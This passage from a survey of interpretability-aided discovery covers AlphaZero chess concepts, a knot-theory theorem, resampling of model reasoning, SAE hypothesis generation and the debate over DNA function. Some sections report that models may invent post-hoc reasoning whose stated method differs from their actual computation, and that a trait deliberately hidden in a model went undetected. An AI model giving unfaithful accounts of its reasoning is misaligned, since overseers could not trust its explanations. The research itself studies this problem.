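A useful concept should help a player who lacks it. For each candidate concept, Schut and colleagues took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20% of the concept's test positions. They trained it on other positions with the same concept and tested it again. Training on random positions from AlphaZero's games, as a control, helped much less. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

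#### Absent from human games

The team then collected the activations that AlphaZero's network produced on grandmasters' games and on its own games. They tried to rebuild each v from the k main patterns in each collection:

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

If the errors are 0.5 and 0.3, the novelty score is 0.2. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every value of k they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Of every 1,000 candidates, 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

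The novelty filter is fairly weak, since a concept can pass by a small margin. Because it compares games, it could also pass an idea that grandmasters already understand but that seldom arises in games. The grandmasters gave more direct evidence of novelty when they described some of the ideas as "something new" and "not natural".

### Teaching the grandmasters

Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each test. They solved one set of puzzles, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and then solved a new set on the same concepts. The researchers never told them what the concepts were. According to the earlier preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the players worked at home and had two hours for each test and one hour for studying.

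| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four players improved. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. With eight rises and two falls producing a net gain of 11 puzzles, the usual standard error across 13 concepts is at least about 0.32. The gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still reasonable evidence that the players did better the second time.

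It is less clear why they did better. The study describes no control group of players who took both tests without studying the concepts. After an hour with AlphaZero's solutions, a grandmaster might have learned only to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it is less likely with top players, because they already search for unusual ideas. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier by chance, since there were few puzzles and the researchers divided them at random.

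A better test would have some grandmasters study AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions before the second set. The researchers used this kind of control when they taught the weaker networks. But few players of this strength are available, and the team chose to use the grandmasters' time to cover as many concepts as possible.

Also, a correct answer meant only that the player had chosen AlphaZero's move. AlphaZero's choices are very good but not perfect, and the preprint mentions a flawed puzzle and a grandmaster who disputed AlphaZero's choice.

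### A bishop that moves twice

One grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on a concept before studying it and two of four afterwards. In one puzzle the grandmaster missed, White has to develop a bishop on the ninth move. The grandmaster put it on e3, a natural choice that helps control the centre. AlphaZero first put it on g5, further up the board. Black's best-known reply is to attack it by pushing a pawn to h6, and the bishop then retreats to e3.

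White has used an extra move, but so has Black, so the position is the same as the one the grandmaster would have reached, except that Black's pawn stands on h6. On h7, the pawn would have helped protect the black king, which castles on that side a move later.

A few moves later, White lets Black capture the queen in return for a knight and a bishop. Players usually count a queen as nine points and a knight and bishop together as six, so White loses three points of material. But Black's king is now exposed, and White has the better position after continuing to develop the other pieces. If the pawn were still on its original square, the same sacrifice would lose the game.

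Chess players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero combines them in a new way. In another puzzle for the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move to prepare a pawn sacrifice near White's own king. The researchers acknowledge that it is unclear exactly what the two puzzles have in common. They compared the concept's direction with those of known concepts and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces, but these are not enough to define the concept.

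The grandmasters may therefore have learned a skill that nobody can yet put into words. This is a normal way to learn chess, but it leaves other players no general claim to test, so the discovery is hard to check.

It is also uncertain how much the internal directions contributed. Players have long learned from chess programs by studying their games and asking them for moves. Here, researchers used the directions to choose and group the puzzles. They could test whether this grouping helped by teaching other grandmasters with puzzles chosen only because AlphaZero's moves were surprising.

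### From a network to a theorem about knots

The result about knots is much more precise. In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space, like a tangled string with its ends joined. Mathematicians tell knots apart with invariants, quantities that stay the same however the loop is moved without cutting it. One invariant is the signature, σ, a whole number that comes from algebra. The space around most knots also has exactly one hyperbolic geometry, which is a kind of curved geometry, so its volume and other geometric measurements are invariants too.

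Before 2021, mathematicians knew of no link between a knot's signature and its hyperbolic geometry. Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, looked for one in these steps:

1. Compute the signature and about a dozen geometric measurements for a large number of knots.
2. Train a small neural network to predict the signature from the measurements. It was right for 78% of new knots, compared with a baseline of 25%, so some relationship evidently existed.
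3. Use attribution to find out which measurements mattered. For each measurement xᵢ, the team averaged |∂L/∂xᵢ| over the knots, where L is the network's prediction error. Three measurements stood out.
4. Train a new network on those three alone. It did just as well.

The three measurements describe the surface of a tube around the knot. This surface forms a parallelogram when cut open and laid flat. One side, the meridian μ, goes around the tube, and the other, the longitude λ, goes along the knot. Mathematicians write the sides as complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part, and turn the parallelogram so that λ is purely real. This leaves three numbers: λ and the real and imaginary parts of μ.

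#### The natural slope

The mathematicians on the team combined the three numbers into a new quantity, the natural slope:

slope(K) = Re(λ/μ) = λ Re(μ) / |μ|²

Here K is the knot and Re means the real part. If you walk on the tube from a point on the meridian, at right angles to the meridian, until you reach it again, you have gone along one longitude minus some number of meridians. That number is the slope. If the parallelogram is a rectangle, you return to your starting point and the slope is zero. A parallelogram that leans a long way has a large positive or negative slope.

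Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, give these examples:

| Knot | λ | μ | Slope | Half the slope | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stevedore knot | 3.93 | 0.72 + 1.02i | 1.83 | 0.91 | 0 |
| 12a52 | 27.72 | −1.28 + 0.51i | −18.61 | −9.30 | −8 |

The signature is roughly half the slope. A straight-line model using only the slope predicted the signature with 78% accuracy, the same as the original network. The researchers could then work with the formula instead of the network.

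#### The conjecture that failed

The team first conjectured that the gap between twice the signature and the slope could not be large unless the knot's volume was large:

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c₁ vol(K) + c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are constants that work for every hyperbolic knot. Several large datasets supported this, but it is false. The mathematicians found counterexamples among about 36,000 knots that they had built from braids for this purpose.

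Davies and colleagues proved that if three strands of a suitable knot run in the same direction and are given q full twists, then for large q the slope is about −9q and twice the signature is about −8q, each with an error that stays below a fixed limit. The gap between them is therefore about q, while the volume stays below a fixed limit, so no choice of c₁ and c₂ can work. Randomly generated knots are unlikely to be twisted so heavily in one place, which helps to explain why the datasets did not reveal the problem.

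The corrected statement, which the team proved, is that there is a constant c such that every hyperbolic knot satisfies

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) / inj(K)³

The new term, inj(K), is the injectivity radius, which measures the tightest place in the space around the knot, outside the tube. It is roughly the radius of the largest ball that fits at every point there without overlapping itself. Heavy twisting creates a very tight place, so inj(K) is small and the inequality allows a larger gap. Halving inj(K) makes the allowed gap eight times as large.

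In practice the injectivity radius is rarely very small, and the slope is a good guide to the signature. The theorem does not give the value of c. The largest value any computed knot required was about 0.234, and the team conjectures that 0.3 is always enough. They also proved a version without the injectivity radius, which corrects the slope for certain very short loops in the space around the knot.

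A proof confirms this discovery for infinitely many knots, more than any dataset could contain. The theorem also has uses elsewhere in topology. Mathematicians can make new three-dimensional spaces by removing the tube around a knot and gluing it back in a different way. Each way of gluing has a number, and only a few ways produce a space without hyperbolic geometry. For one well-known knot with signature −8 and slope about −18.2, the numbers for those few are 16, 17, 18, 18.5, 19 and 20. The theorem explains why they lie near −2 times the signature, which is 16 for this knot.

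### How much the network contributed

In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (2021), the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued that the neural network played a small part in the knot theorem. The network showed that three of about a dozen numbers largely predicted the signature. People chose the measurements, invented the slope, found the counterexamples and wrote the proof. Neural networks are most useful when thousands of inputs have a very complicated relationship to the output, as with images. The knot problem had few inputs, millions of examples and a simple formula, so Davis thought conventional statistics would probably have been enough.

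Davis did not run such an analysis, but the mathematicians' account lends some support to the argument. Davies and colleagues describe making scatter plots of various invariants early in the project. They report that the most striking and least expected link was between σ and Re(μ). Such a plot requires no network, but it might not have shown that the imaginary part matters, because the slope depends on that part only through |μ|², whereas attribution identified all three quantities at once.

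Davis accepts that the neural network mattered more for another result in the same *Nature* paper. This result concerns permutations, which are ways of reordering a list. For a pair of permutations, mathematicians can compute an expression called a Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial and draw a diagram of connected points called a Bruhat interval. According to a 40-year-old conjecture, the polynomial can be worked out from the unlabelled diagram alone. Some of these diagrams have more than 360,000 points, so people cannot easily find patterns in them by eye.

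Davies and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the polynomials from the drawings. Attribution showed that a particular type of connection was unusually common in the parts of the drawings that most affected the predictions, even though the network had no labels for the types. This surprised the mathematicians and led them to a way of splitting each drawing into two simpler parts. They proved that at least one such split always gives the right polynomial, and conjectured that every such split does. If true, this would settle the old conjecture. They checked the new conjecture on about three million drawings.

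Davis still objected to the claim that the network had guided intuition. In his view, the network identified features that seemed important, and the mathematicians gained their understanding by working on the problem themselves. That is a fair description of both results, but knowing where to look was valuable for the large drawings.

### What made the checks possible

The mathematicians could turn a clue into a proof because they worked with exact quantities. If the network had relied on a coincidence in the data, nobody could have proved the resulting formula, and a deliberate search found counterexamples to the false conjecture. Chess also has exact rules, and AlphaZero could supply new puzzles and answers on demand. Goodfire had neither exact rules nor a ready supply of new cases when it tested its Alzheimer's signal on 25 people.

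The number of variables also mattered, because people could write down a formula with only three measurements of a knot. But a chess concept is a direction among thousands of neurons, and the researchers could convey it only through examples. Both teams also depended on experts. It took mathematicians to see that three numbers describing a parallelogram might combine into a slope, and few people other than grandmasters could have judged whether AlphaZero's plans were new.

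The approach does not suit every problem in mathematics. Davies and colleagues point out that researchers must be able to generate a lot of data, and that the pattern must appear in examples small enough to compute. Their false conjecture also shows that a pattern can hold in millions of examples and fail elsewhere.

### Now that AI models prove theorems

AI models can now prove new theorems directly, which the 2021 networks could not attempt. The knot network received a list of numbers, with no information about what a knot was, and predicted the signature. Today a mathematician can ask a model to propose a relationship, search for counterexamples and write the proof. The model writes out its argument, so nobody has to examine activations to get the result, although a long AI-written proof can be hard to understand.

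The older method may still be useful for finding a relationship that nobody has thought to state. It also needs little computing power, since the 2021 networks took only hours to train on a single graphics processor. It is unclear how many mathematicians still use the method.

Researchers in biology still work in much the same way. Goodfire, for example, replaced Pleiades with a simple regression, as the knot team replaced its network with the slope. Better theorem-proving does not remove the need for this work, because a claim about cells or patients needs an experiment, and biologists have to decide which experiment to run.

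## Understanding long reasoning text and large text collections

Language models often write thousands of words of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they give an answer. This text is usually in plain language, but it is full of false starts, repeated checks and routine arithmetic, and a reader cannot easily tell which steps led to the answer. A collection of 100,000 speeches or reviews poses a similar problem, because each text is easy to understand but there are too many to read. Researchers have developed tools for both problems, and many of these tools do not examine the internals of the model that wrote the text.

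### Finding the sentences that matter

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, developed a test of whether a sentence affects the final answer. They applied it to DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B, an open reasoning model with about 14 billion weights. They chose ten hard mathematics questions that the model got right between 25% and 75% of the time, and studied one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences. The test has four steps:

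1. Keep the reasoning text up to just before the chosen sentence, and have the model write the rest 100 times.
2. Keep the text up to and including the sentence, and have the model write the rest another 100 times.
3. From the first set, discard the continuations that begin with a sentence close in meaning to the original.
4. Compare the final answers in the two sets.

The score is Σ p(a) ln(p(a) / q(a)), a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. p(a) is the share of continuations that end in answer a without the original sentence, and q(a) is the share with it. The score is zero if the sentence doesn't change these shares.

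One problem was to find how many binary digits, or bits, the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four bits, so the model first multiplied five by four and got 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and a leading zero doesn't count. In sentence 13 the model proposed converting the number to decimal instead. This gave 419,430, which lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹ and therefore needs 19 bits. The model's chance of ending with the correct answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13.

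As an invented example, suppose that of 100 continuations with sentence 13, 80 end in the answer 19 and the rest in the answer 20. Of 100 continuations without it, 40 begin with much the same proposal, so the researchers discard them. If 24 of the remaining 60 end in 19, the score is 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2) ≈ 0.38. If the researchers had kept the 40 near-copies, 32 of which ended in 19, the score would have been 0.15. The sentence would have looked less important just because the model was likely to write something similar anyway.

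Bogdan and colleagues list five real replacements for sentence 13. Two were proposals to convert the number, and both led to the correct answer. Another gave the first digit as 0110, which shows the zero that matters, but still led to a wrong answer.

Earlier researchers often interrupted a model partway through its reasoning and made it answer immediately. This method gives the highest scores to calculations and misses the importance of sentence 13, because the model has not yet done the calculation that the sentence leads to. With resampling, the most important sentences were plans and expressions of doubt, including those where the model reversed an earlier step. Calculations made up about a third of all sentences but mattered less, since an earlier plan had often determined them. A smaller reasoning model gave similar results.

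A sentence can influence later reasoning without improving the answer. In another problem, the model had to work out how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs for the page numbers of a 488-page book. It calculated 89 and then remarked that this seemed a large difference, which made several later checking sentences 25 to 32 percentage points more likely. The model had counted 48 numbers ending in 4 when there are 49, so the correct answer is 90. Its final answer was still wrong after the checks.

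These results come from only ten questions, all chosen because the model could easily get them right or wrong. Bogdan and colleagues cite earlier work in which many sentences could be deleted or rewritten with little effect on accuracy. Resampling also takes a lot of compute. A solution of average length needs about 14,400 continuations, or roughly 30 million tokens.

### Looking inside the network that wrote the text

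Resampling requires no access to a model's weights or activations. It counts as interpretability if the term includes finding which inputs an output depends on, because the model's earlier sentences are part of its input. Some safety researchers define interpretability more narrowly, as techniques that rely on human understanding of a model's internal computation. Resampling does not meet that definition because it studies only the model's text.

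Bogdan and colleagues also studied the model's attention heads, components that control how much it draws on each earlier token when computing the next one. They averaged each head's attention weights over whole sentences and found that some heads concentrated on a few earlier sentences. These "receiver heads" attended more to plans, doubts and checks than to calculations.

The two methods give similar results for plans and doubts, but not for checks, which received a lot of attention but had little effect on the final answer when resampled. Across all sentences, the correlation between the attention a sentence received and its measured effect on later sentences averaged only 0.22. Attention is therefore a poor substitute for resampling, although measuring it takes much less compute.

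Ablation gave some evidence that the receiver heads matter. The model normally solved 64% of a set of test problems. When the researchers switched off 512 receiver heads, more than a quarter of all its heads, it solved 28%. When they switched off the same number of other heads in the same layers, it solved 37%. The gap was much smaller with 256 heads switched off, when the model solved 49% without the receiver heads and 53% without the other heads.

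The researchers also blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured how the model's predictions for each later sentence changed. In the base-16 solution, this linked sentence 12, which expresses doubt about 20 bits, to sentence 43, which points out a conflict, and sentence 66, which explains the conflict by noting that leading zeros don't count. Such links could give a reader a short outline of a long solution. But blocking attention puts the model into states that did not occur in training, and the results correlated only weakly with those from resampling (0.20 on average).

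### Newer ways to map reasoning text

Removing a sentence from a model's reasoning once may not remove its idea, because the model can return to it later. *Thought Branches* (2025), a follow-up to *Thought Anchors*, therefore resamples repeatedly to measure how resilient a sentence is. *Landscape of Thoughts* (2025) proposes a way to visualise reasoning and argues that such tools should work with varying levels of access to the model. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) looks inside the network for the mechanisms behind reasoning operations.

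Other tools condense many solutions at once. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, ran 1,000 short solutions to school mathematics problems through a language model and recorded which SAE features were active. The model only processed the text, so it did not matter who or what had written the solutions. The researchers kept the 500 features whose labels were closest to "step by step reasoning" and used them to group the solutions.

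This produced three styles: solutions that proceed by "first" and "then", solutions that argue with "so" and "since", and solutions that go straight to the calculation. Standard methods instead grouped the solutions by subject, such as money or time. The styles overlapped somewhat. A language model given only descriptions of the three groups correctly placed between 55% and 75% of each group's solutions. The solutions were only a few sentences long, so the result doesn't show that the method can summarise a solution of 144 sentences.

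### Whether reasoning text reports its real causes

Resampling showed that sentence 13 changed the answer, but it did not show why the model wrote that sentence, or whether something the model never mentioned also affected the answer. Reasoning text is faithful if it reports the real causes of the answer. Text can affect the answer without being faithful, just as a person can talk themselves into a decision without mentioning their main motive.

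*Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025) tested how much models rely on reasoning by changing whether the final answer was visible in the prompt. Models did well mainly when they could see the answer. They could produce coherent reasoning for an answer they had been given, but were poor at working out the answer from the reasoning alone. The study concludes that models may often make up such reasoning afterwards to justify the answer. A fluent explanation therefore may not show how a model reached its answer. But the test supplied answers or reasoning in the prompt rather than letting models work through problems by themselves. On Bogdan's questions, changing one sentence of the reasoning could change the answer, so the model clearly relied on its reasoning to some extent.

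Studies of model internals show that a model's text can leave out much of its computation. Peng and colleagues describe work by Anthropic on a model that wrote a couplet rhyming "grab it" with "rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" was already active before the model began the second line, which suggests that it had planned the rhyme, and further interventions supported this. The Anthropic researchers also studied how a model added 36 and 59. They found one feature for a final digit of 5 and another for adding numbers near 40 and 50, which together gave 95. If the model had explained that it carried the 1, it would have described a valid method that it did not use.

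### AI-written proofs

Understanding a model's reasoning is especially valuable when its answer is new to everyone. AI models now prove new theorems and write some of the proofs as code that a computer can check.

A program such as Lean checks every step of this code, so a proof it accepts is correct. A mathematician still has to confirm that the code states the intended theorem. The mathematician may also read a correct proof without learning why the theorem is true or how anyone would have thought of the argument.

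Nobody appears to have used an interpretability method to help a reader understand one of these proofs. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan and colleagues worked on questions with short answers, which are easy to count over 100 attempts. A proof has no short answer, although a proof checker could record whether each attempt succeeded. Outsiders also cannot resample a model that its developer has not released. Research-level reasoning may be far longer than the solutions in that paper and need far more compute to resample.

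It is also unclear how much such a study would add. Proof code already records which earlier results each step uses, so a reader can follow the logic without knowing anything about the network, but it doesn't show why the model chose that route. If the model's reasoning text was saved, resampling might find the sentence where the model settled on the successful plan. A mathematician would still have to work out an explanation from that sentence, as the knot researchers did after attribution singled out three measurements.

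### Finding patterns in thousands of texts

With a large collection of texts, researchers often want to know which features of the texts predict some outcome, such as clicks on a headline. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, introduced a method called HypotheSAEs for this. It works as follows:

1. Use a language model to turn each text into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. Train an SAE on these lists. About 1,000 features are enough, because they have to describe only one collection.
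2. Predict the outcome y from the features' activity Z by choosing weights β that minimise (1/N)‖y − Zβ‖² + λ‖β‖₁, where N is the number of texts. The second term sets most weights to zero. Adjust λ until exactly 20 features remain.
3. For each of these features, show a language model ten texts where it is strongly active and ten where it is weakly active, and ask what distinguishes them. Repeat this three times and keep the most accurate description.
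4. Have a language model mark which of the held-back texts fit each description, and test whether the marks predict the outcome.

A mathematical result connects steps 2 and 3. Let S be the difference in the average outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, between texts where a feature fires and texts where it doesn't. The description is then guaranteed to separate the texts by at least S − δ, where

δ = (1 − the lower of precision and recall) / (the share of texts without the concept)

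If the feature's activity and its description leave out different shares of the texts, the bound uses the smaller share. Suppose S is 0.20 and 90% of texts lack the concept. With precision and recall of 0.95, δ is about 0.06, so the description is guaranteed to separate the texts by at least 0.14. With precision and recall of 0.80, δ is about 0.22, which is larger than S, so the bound guarantees nothing. The result shows why accurate descriptions matter, but the guarantee is useful only when they are very accurate.

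Movva and colleagues tried the method on three real text collections and generated 20 hypotheses for each. They counted a hypothesis as supported if it still predicted the outcome on new texts after they accounted for the other 19 and corrected for running many tests.

| Collection | Training data | Outcome | Supported, HypotheSAEs | Supported, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upworthy headlines | 8,800 pairs | Which headline got more clicks | 15 | 5 |
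| Yelp restaurant reviews | 200,000 reviews | Star rating | 15 | 12 |
| Speeches in the US Congress | 114,000 speeches | Speaker's party | 15 | 10 |

On the speeches, HypotheSAEs took 18 minutes and cost $1.29. Two other methods that relied more on language models took about 10 and 15 hours and cost $11 and $70.

Some of the hypotheses are more precise than earlier findings. Previous researchers had found that negative words attract clicks. HypotheSAEs linked clicks to embarrassing situations and offensive behaviour, and found that headlines with a question for the reader got fewer clicks. For the speeches, an earlier study had listed 300 phrases that mark a speaker's party. These phrases predicted the party with an AUROC of 0.61, and adding 33 hypotheses from HypotheSAEs raised this to 0.74.

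These are associations, and new texts from the same collection can confirm them without showing what causes them. Upworthy showed readers one of two headlines at random, so the wording must have caused any real difference in clicks. But two headlines can differ in many ways at once, so a difference in clicks doesn't show which change in wording caused it.

#### A misleading phrase

In *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*, Sengupta, Marini and colleagues (2026) ran HypotheSAEs on the speeches, and the method picked out the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" as a strong sign that the speaker was a Republican. This was because members of the majority party say it most, and 95% of the speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority. In sessions with a Democratic majority, the phrase pointed to Democrats instead. Testing on held-out speeches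 could not reveal the error because most of them also came from sessions with a Republican majority.

Researchers can correct for such factors if they think of them. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) changes step 2 to account for factors the researcher names, such as which party held the majority. The SAE stays the same, since step 2 can use any statistical model.

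### Known and unknown concepts

HypotheSAEs succeeded while SAEs were doing badly on other tasks. SAEs performed worse than simpler classifiers, and they were worse than plain prompting at steering a model towards a chosen topic. After such results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority.

Peng and colleagues try to reconcile the failures of SAEs with their successes. In the tasks where SAEs failed, the researcher already knew the concept and wanted to detect it or make the model use it, whereas in the tasks where they succeeded, the researcher had a question and wanted to find the concept that answered it. An "unknown" concept in this sense can be a familiar one. For example, a researcher may understand surprise without knowing that it predicts clicks.

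Their best argument is that when an SAE only suggests a hypothesis, its mistakes don't affect the test of that hypothesis. If a feature for surprise misses half the surprising headlines, it is a poor detector, but it can still suggest that surprise matters. Researchers can then mark surprise in the headlines directly, without using the feature.

The distinction fits the evidence reasonably well, though Kenny Peng and Rajiv Movva, who lead the argument for it, also developed HypotheSAEs, one of its two main examples of success. Exceptions include the personal-data detector Goodfire built for Rakuten, where SAE features worked better than raw activations on a known concept. Peng and colleagues accept that SAEs may also prove useful for known concepts.

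Other researchers have taken up the approach. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) places it within a growing literature in economics and computer science on generating hypotheses automatically, and *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses it to find cues that distinguish AI-written text from human writing.

### Would a language model do as well?

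A simpler method than SAEs may be just as good at finding unknown concepts. A researcher could give a language model a sample of the texts and ask what distinguishes them. HypotheSAEs outperformed some methods of this kind, but language models have since improved and researchers have found better ways to use them.

Sengupta and colleagues found that on eight of ten tasks, asking GPT-4o to predict the outcome directly was more accurate than using HypotheSAEs' hypotheses. This comparison is not quite fair, because a prediction alone gives the researcher no hypothesis to study. Five of the ten tasks also had fewer than 1,000 examples, which is very little data for training an SAE. On 40,000 speeches from Congress, the two methods were almost equally accurate, at 73.7% and 73.9%.

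Their own system, ExperiGen, is a stronger competing method. One language-model agent proposes a hypothesis, and another writes code to test it and reports the results, which the first uses to refine the hypothesis. ExperiGen rejected the "unanimous consent" hypothesis after accounting for the session. It found two to four times as many statistically supported hypotheses as earlier methods, and data scientists who reviewed them judged fewer than 5% to be false, compared with 20–25% for the earlier methods.

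An experiment also supported one of ExperiGen's hypotheses, that web forms attract more sign-ups when they are centred and have a soft shadow. A large consumer brand showed this design to a random half of its visitors and got 15,100 sign-ups, against 3,400 for the old design. The discovery, confirmed at least for that company's website, was made without examining a model's internals.

SAEs may still have an advantage when the pattern is rare and the collection is large. Jiang and colleagues hid ten texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE method found the combinations, but whether a language model found them depended on the order of the texts.

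They then searched 10,000 of the examples used to train a language model called Tulu 3. Features for mathematics in the prompts tended to occur with a feature for hope in the responses, because many of the model solutions contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". A language model given the same data missed this. Tests with new prompts showed that Tulu 3 had learned the phrase and even used it in answers to some coding questions. Tulu 3's developers had asked for the phrase when generating the data, which independently explains the link. The discovery about the dataset is therefore confirmed, like the viral contamination that SAE features revealed in DNA databases.

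Researchers have also compared the two approaches at describing how one model's answers differ from another's. Jiang and colleagues reported that SAEs revealed larger differences than a language model did, at between an eighth and half of the cost. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) then improved the language-model method and found that the two methods produced about equally accurate and interesting findings.

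The two methods' findings differed mainly in level of detail. When the researchers compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language model found that the newer one used more tables, while the SAE method found more vertical bars and hyphens, the characters that make up a table. A direct count confirmed that the share of answers containing tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. In another comparison, only the language model detected that one model's answers had shrunk from about 496 tokens to 68. An SAE therefore seems most useful for small or rare patterns, and a language model for patterns that are easier to describe in general terms.

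Kempf and colleagues hid a trait in one of their models by training it to assume that its user was a woman. Neither method detected the trait, because the model never stated this assumption in its answers to their prompts. The researchers suggest that access to the model's internals might have revealed it.

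## How biologists decide whether unexplained DNA has a function

Many SAE features in DNA and protein models match no label, and it is hard to tell which mean anything. Biologists have a similar problem with DNA. Just over 1% of the human genome codes for protein, and they have argued since the 1960s about how much of the rest is useful. Their record is mixed. For years they could not explain some repeated DNA sequences in bacteria that turned out to belong to an immune system. Later, a very large project counted biochemical activity as function, and critics have disputed its headline figure ever since.

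### How biologists explained CRISPR

In 1987 a team led by Nakata found five copies of a short sequence next to a gene in *E. coli*. This was the first report of a CRISPR array, according to *The CRISPR conundrum*, a history of the subject. The repeats lay in non-coding DNA and attracted little interest. Other researchers soon found repeats in tuberculosis bacteria and used the spacers between them to tell strains apart, though they didn't know what the spacers were for.

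During the 1990s, biologists found similar repeats in many distantly related microbes. By the time the name CRISPR appeared in print in 2002, they recognised that such a widespread arrangement probably does something useful, but they still did not know what.

The explanation came from the spacers. Francisco Mojica and his colleagues compared about 4,500 of them, from 67 strains of microbes, with databases of known sequences. According to *The CRISPR-Cas System and Clinical Applications of CRISPR-Based Gene Editing in Hematology*, 88 spacers had a match, 47 with phages, 10 with plasmids (small pieces of DNA that pass between bacteria) and 31 with ordinary chromosomal DNA. Mojica had also found a microbe that was resistant to a phage matching one of its spacers. Leading journals rejected the work, and a lesser-known one published it in February 2005. *Advances in CRISPR/Cas9* credits three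 groups with linking CRISPR to immunity that year.

Only 2% of the spacers matched any known sequence, but biologists had sequenced few phages by then, so a low rate was to be expected. They still had only a hypothesis that spacers gave bacteria immunity to phages. In 2007 researchers tested it by adding and deleting spacers that matched phage DNA. As *CRISPR-Cas9-Based Technology and Its Relevance to Gene Editing in Parkinson's Disease* describes, this changed the bacteria's resistance to phages, which confirmed the hypothesis.

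The explanation therefore came from the match to viruses in 2005, which depended on information from outside the bacterial genome. From the repeats alone, biologists could tell only that there was something to explain. Evo 2's prophage feature also seems to detect the layout of these repeats.

### ENCODE and the 80% figure

In September 2012, the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements (ENCODE), a project of more than 400 scientists, published 30 papers on the human genome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Genomics and Postgenomics*, the claim that 80.4% of human DNA has a "biochemical function" angered critics. Many people took it to mean that there was almost no junk DNA, which is DNA of no use to the organism. Tom Gingeras, one of the project's senior scientists, said in National Geographic's *encode the rough guide to the human genome* that almost every nucleotide,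 or base, had a function "of some sort or another".

ENCODE's lead analyst explained the 80% figure on the day of publication (Birney (2012), in *encode my own thoughts*). A stretch of DNA counted toward it if an experiment detected a specific activity there, such as a protein binding to the DNA or the cell copying it into RNA (transcription). Transcription accounted for the largest share. Birney did not find the figure surprising, because genes with their introns cover about 60% of the genome and cells transcribe the introns along with the rest of each gene.

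Birney also gave a stricter count, in which places where a protein clearly touches specific bases covered 8% of the genome, and adding exons brought this to 9%. He thought ENCODE had found at most half of these elements, which gives 18%, and that it was reasonable to round this up to 20%. He had wanted to publicise both 20% and 80%, but the project chose 80% alone because it included every experiment and conveyed a genome "alive with activity".

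### Two senses of function

Philosophers distinguish two senses of "function". A part's causal role is whatever it does now, and its selected effect is what natural selection favoured it for. Pumping blood and making a thumping sound are both causal roles of the heart, but only pumping is a selected effect, because it explains why animals have hearts.

In *On causal roles and selected effects*, Doolittle and Brunet (2017) argue that people who want to abandon the idea of junk DNA confuse different meanings of "function". They estimate that perhaps 90% of human DNA is active but does not contribute to fitness through its sequence. Birney had already accepted that some of the activity ENCODE measured was "biologically neutral", meaning that it occurs reliably in the same cells but makes no difference to natural selection.

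A causal role can still matter to a scientist or a doctor. Birney mentions the shape of the nose, which DNA may influence without selection favouring one shape over another. But activity alone doesn't establish a causal role in the body, because a protein can bind to DNA without affecting any gene.

Researchers can look for selected function by measuring how quickly DNA sequences change. Natural selection tends to remove harmful mutations, so useful sequences change more slowly than DNA in which mutations make no difference. Estimates of the functional share of the genome based on this method are far below 80%.

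| What researchers counted | Share of the human genome |
|---|---|
| DNA conserved between humans and mice | About 5% |
| DNA that selection preserves, according to Graur | Under 10% |
| DNA under selection, including more recent selection | 10–15% |
| Exons and clear protein contacts that ENCODE found | 9% |
| The same, allowing for those it missed | About 20% |
| Any specific biochemical activity | 80% |

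Birney treats the 5% as a minimum. It is a share of 50-base windows, and some bases in those windows are not conserved, but a comparison with mice also misses DNA that became useful only in our lineage. ENCODE looked for such DNA by comparing genetic variants among living people. Variants inside its active regions tended to be rarer than those outside, which suggests that selection was removing some of them. This is good evidence that some of the active DNA matters, but Birney acknowledged that the amount is hard to calculate from these data.

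### The objections of Graur and Doolittle

In 2013 the evolutionary biologist Dan Graur and colleagues published a scathing reply to ENCODE's claim that 80% of the genome is functional. Their abstract, reproduced on Occam's Typewriter, contrasts that figure with the less than 10% of the genome that selection preserves. If both figures were right, at least 70% of the genome would have functions that no mutation could damage.

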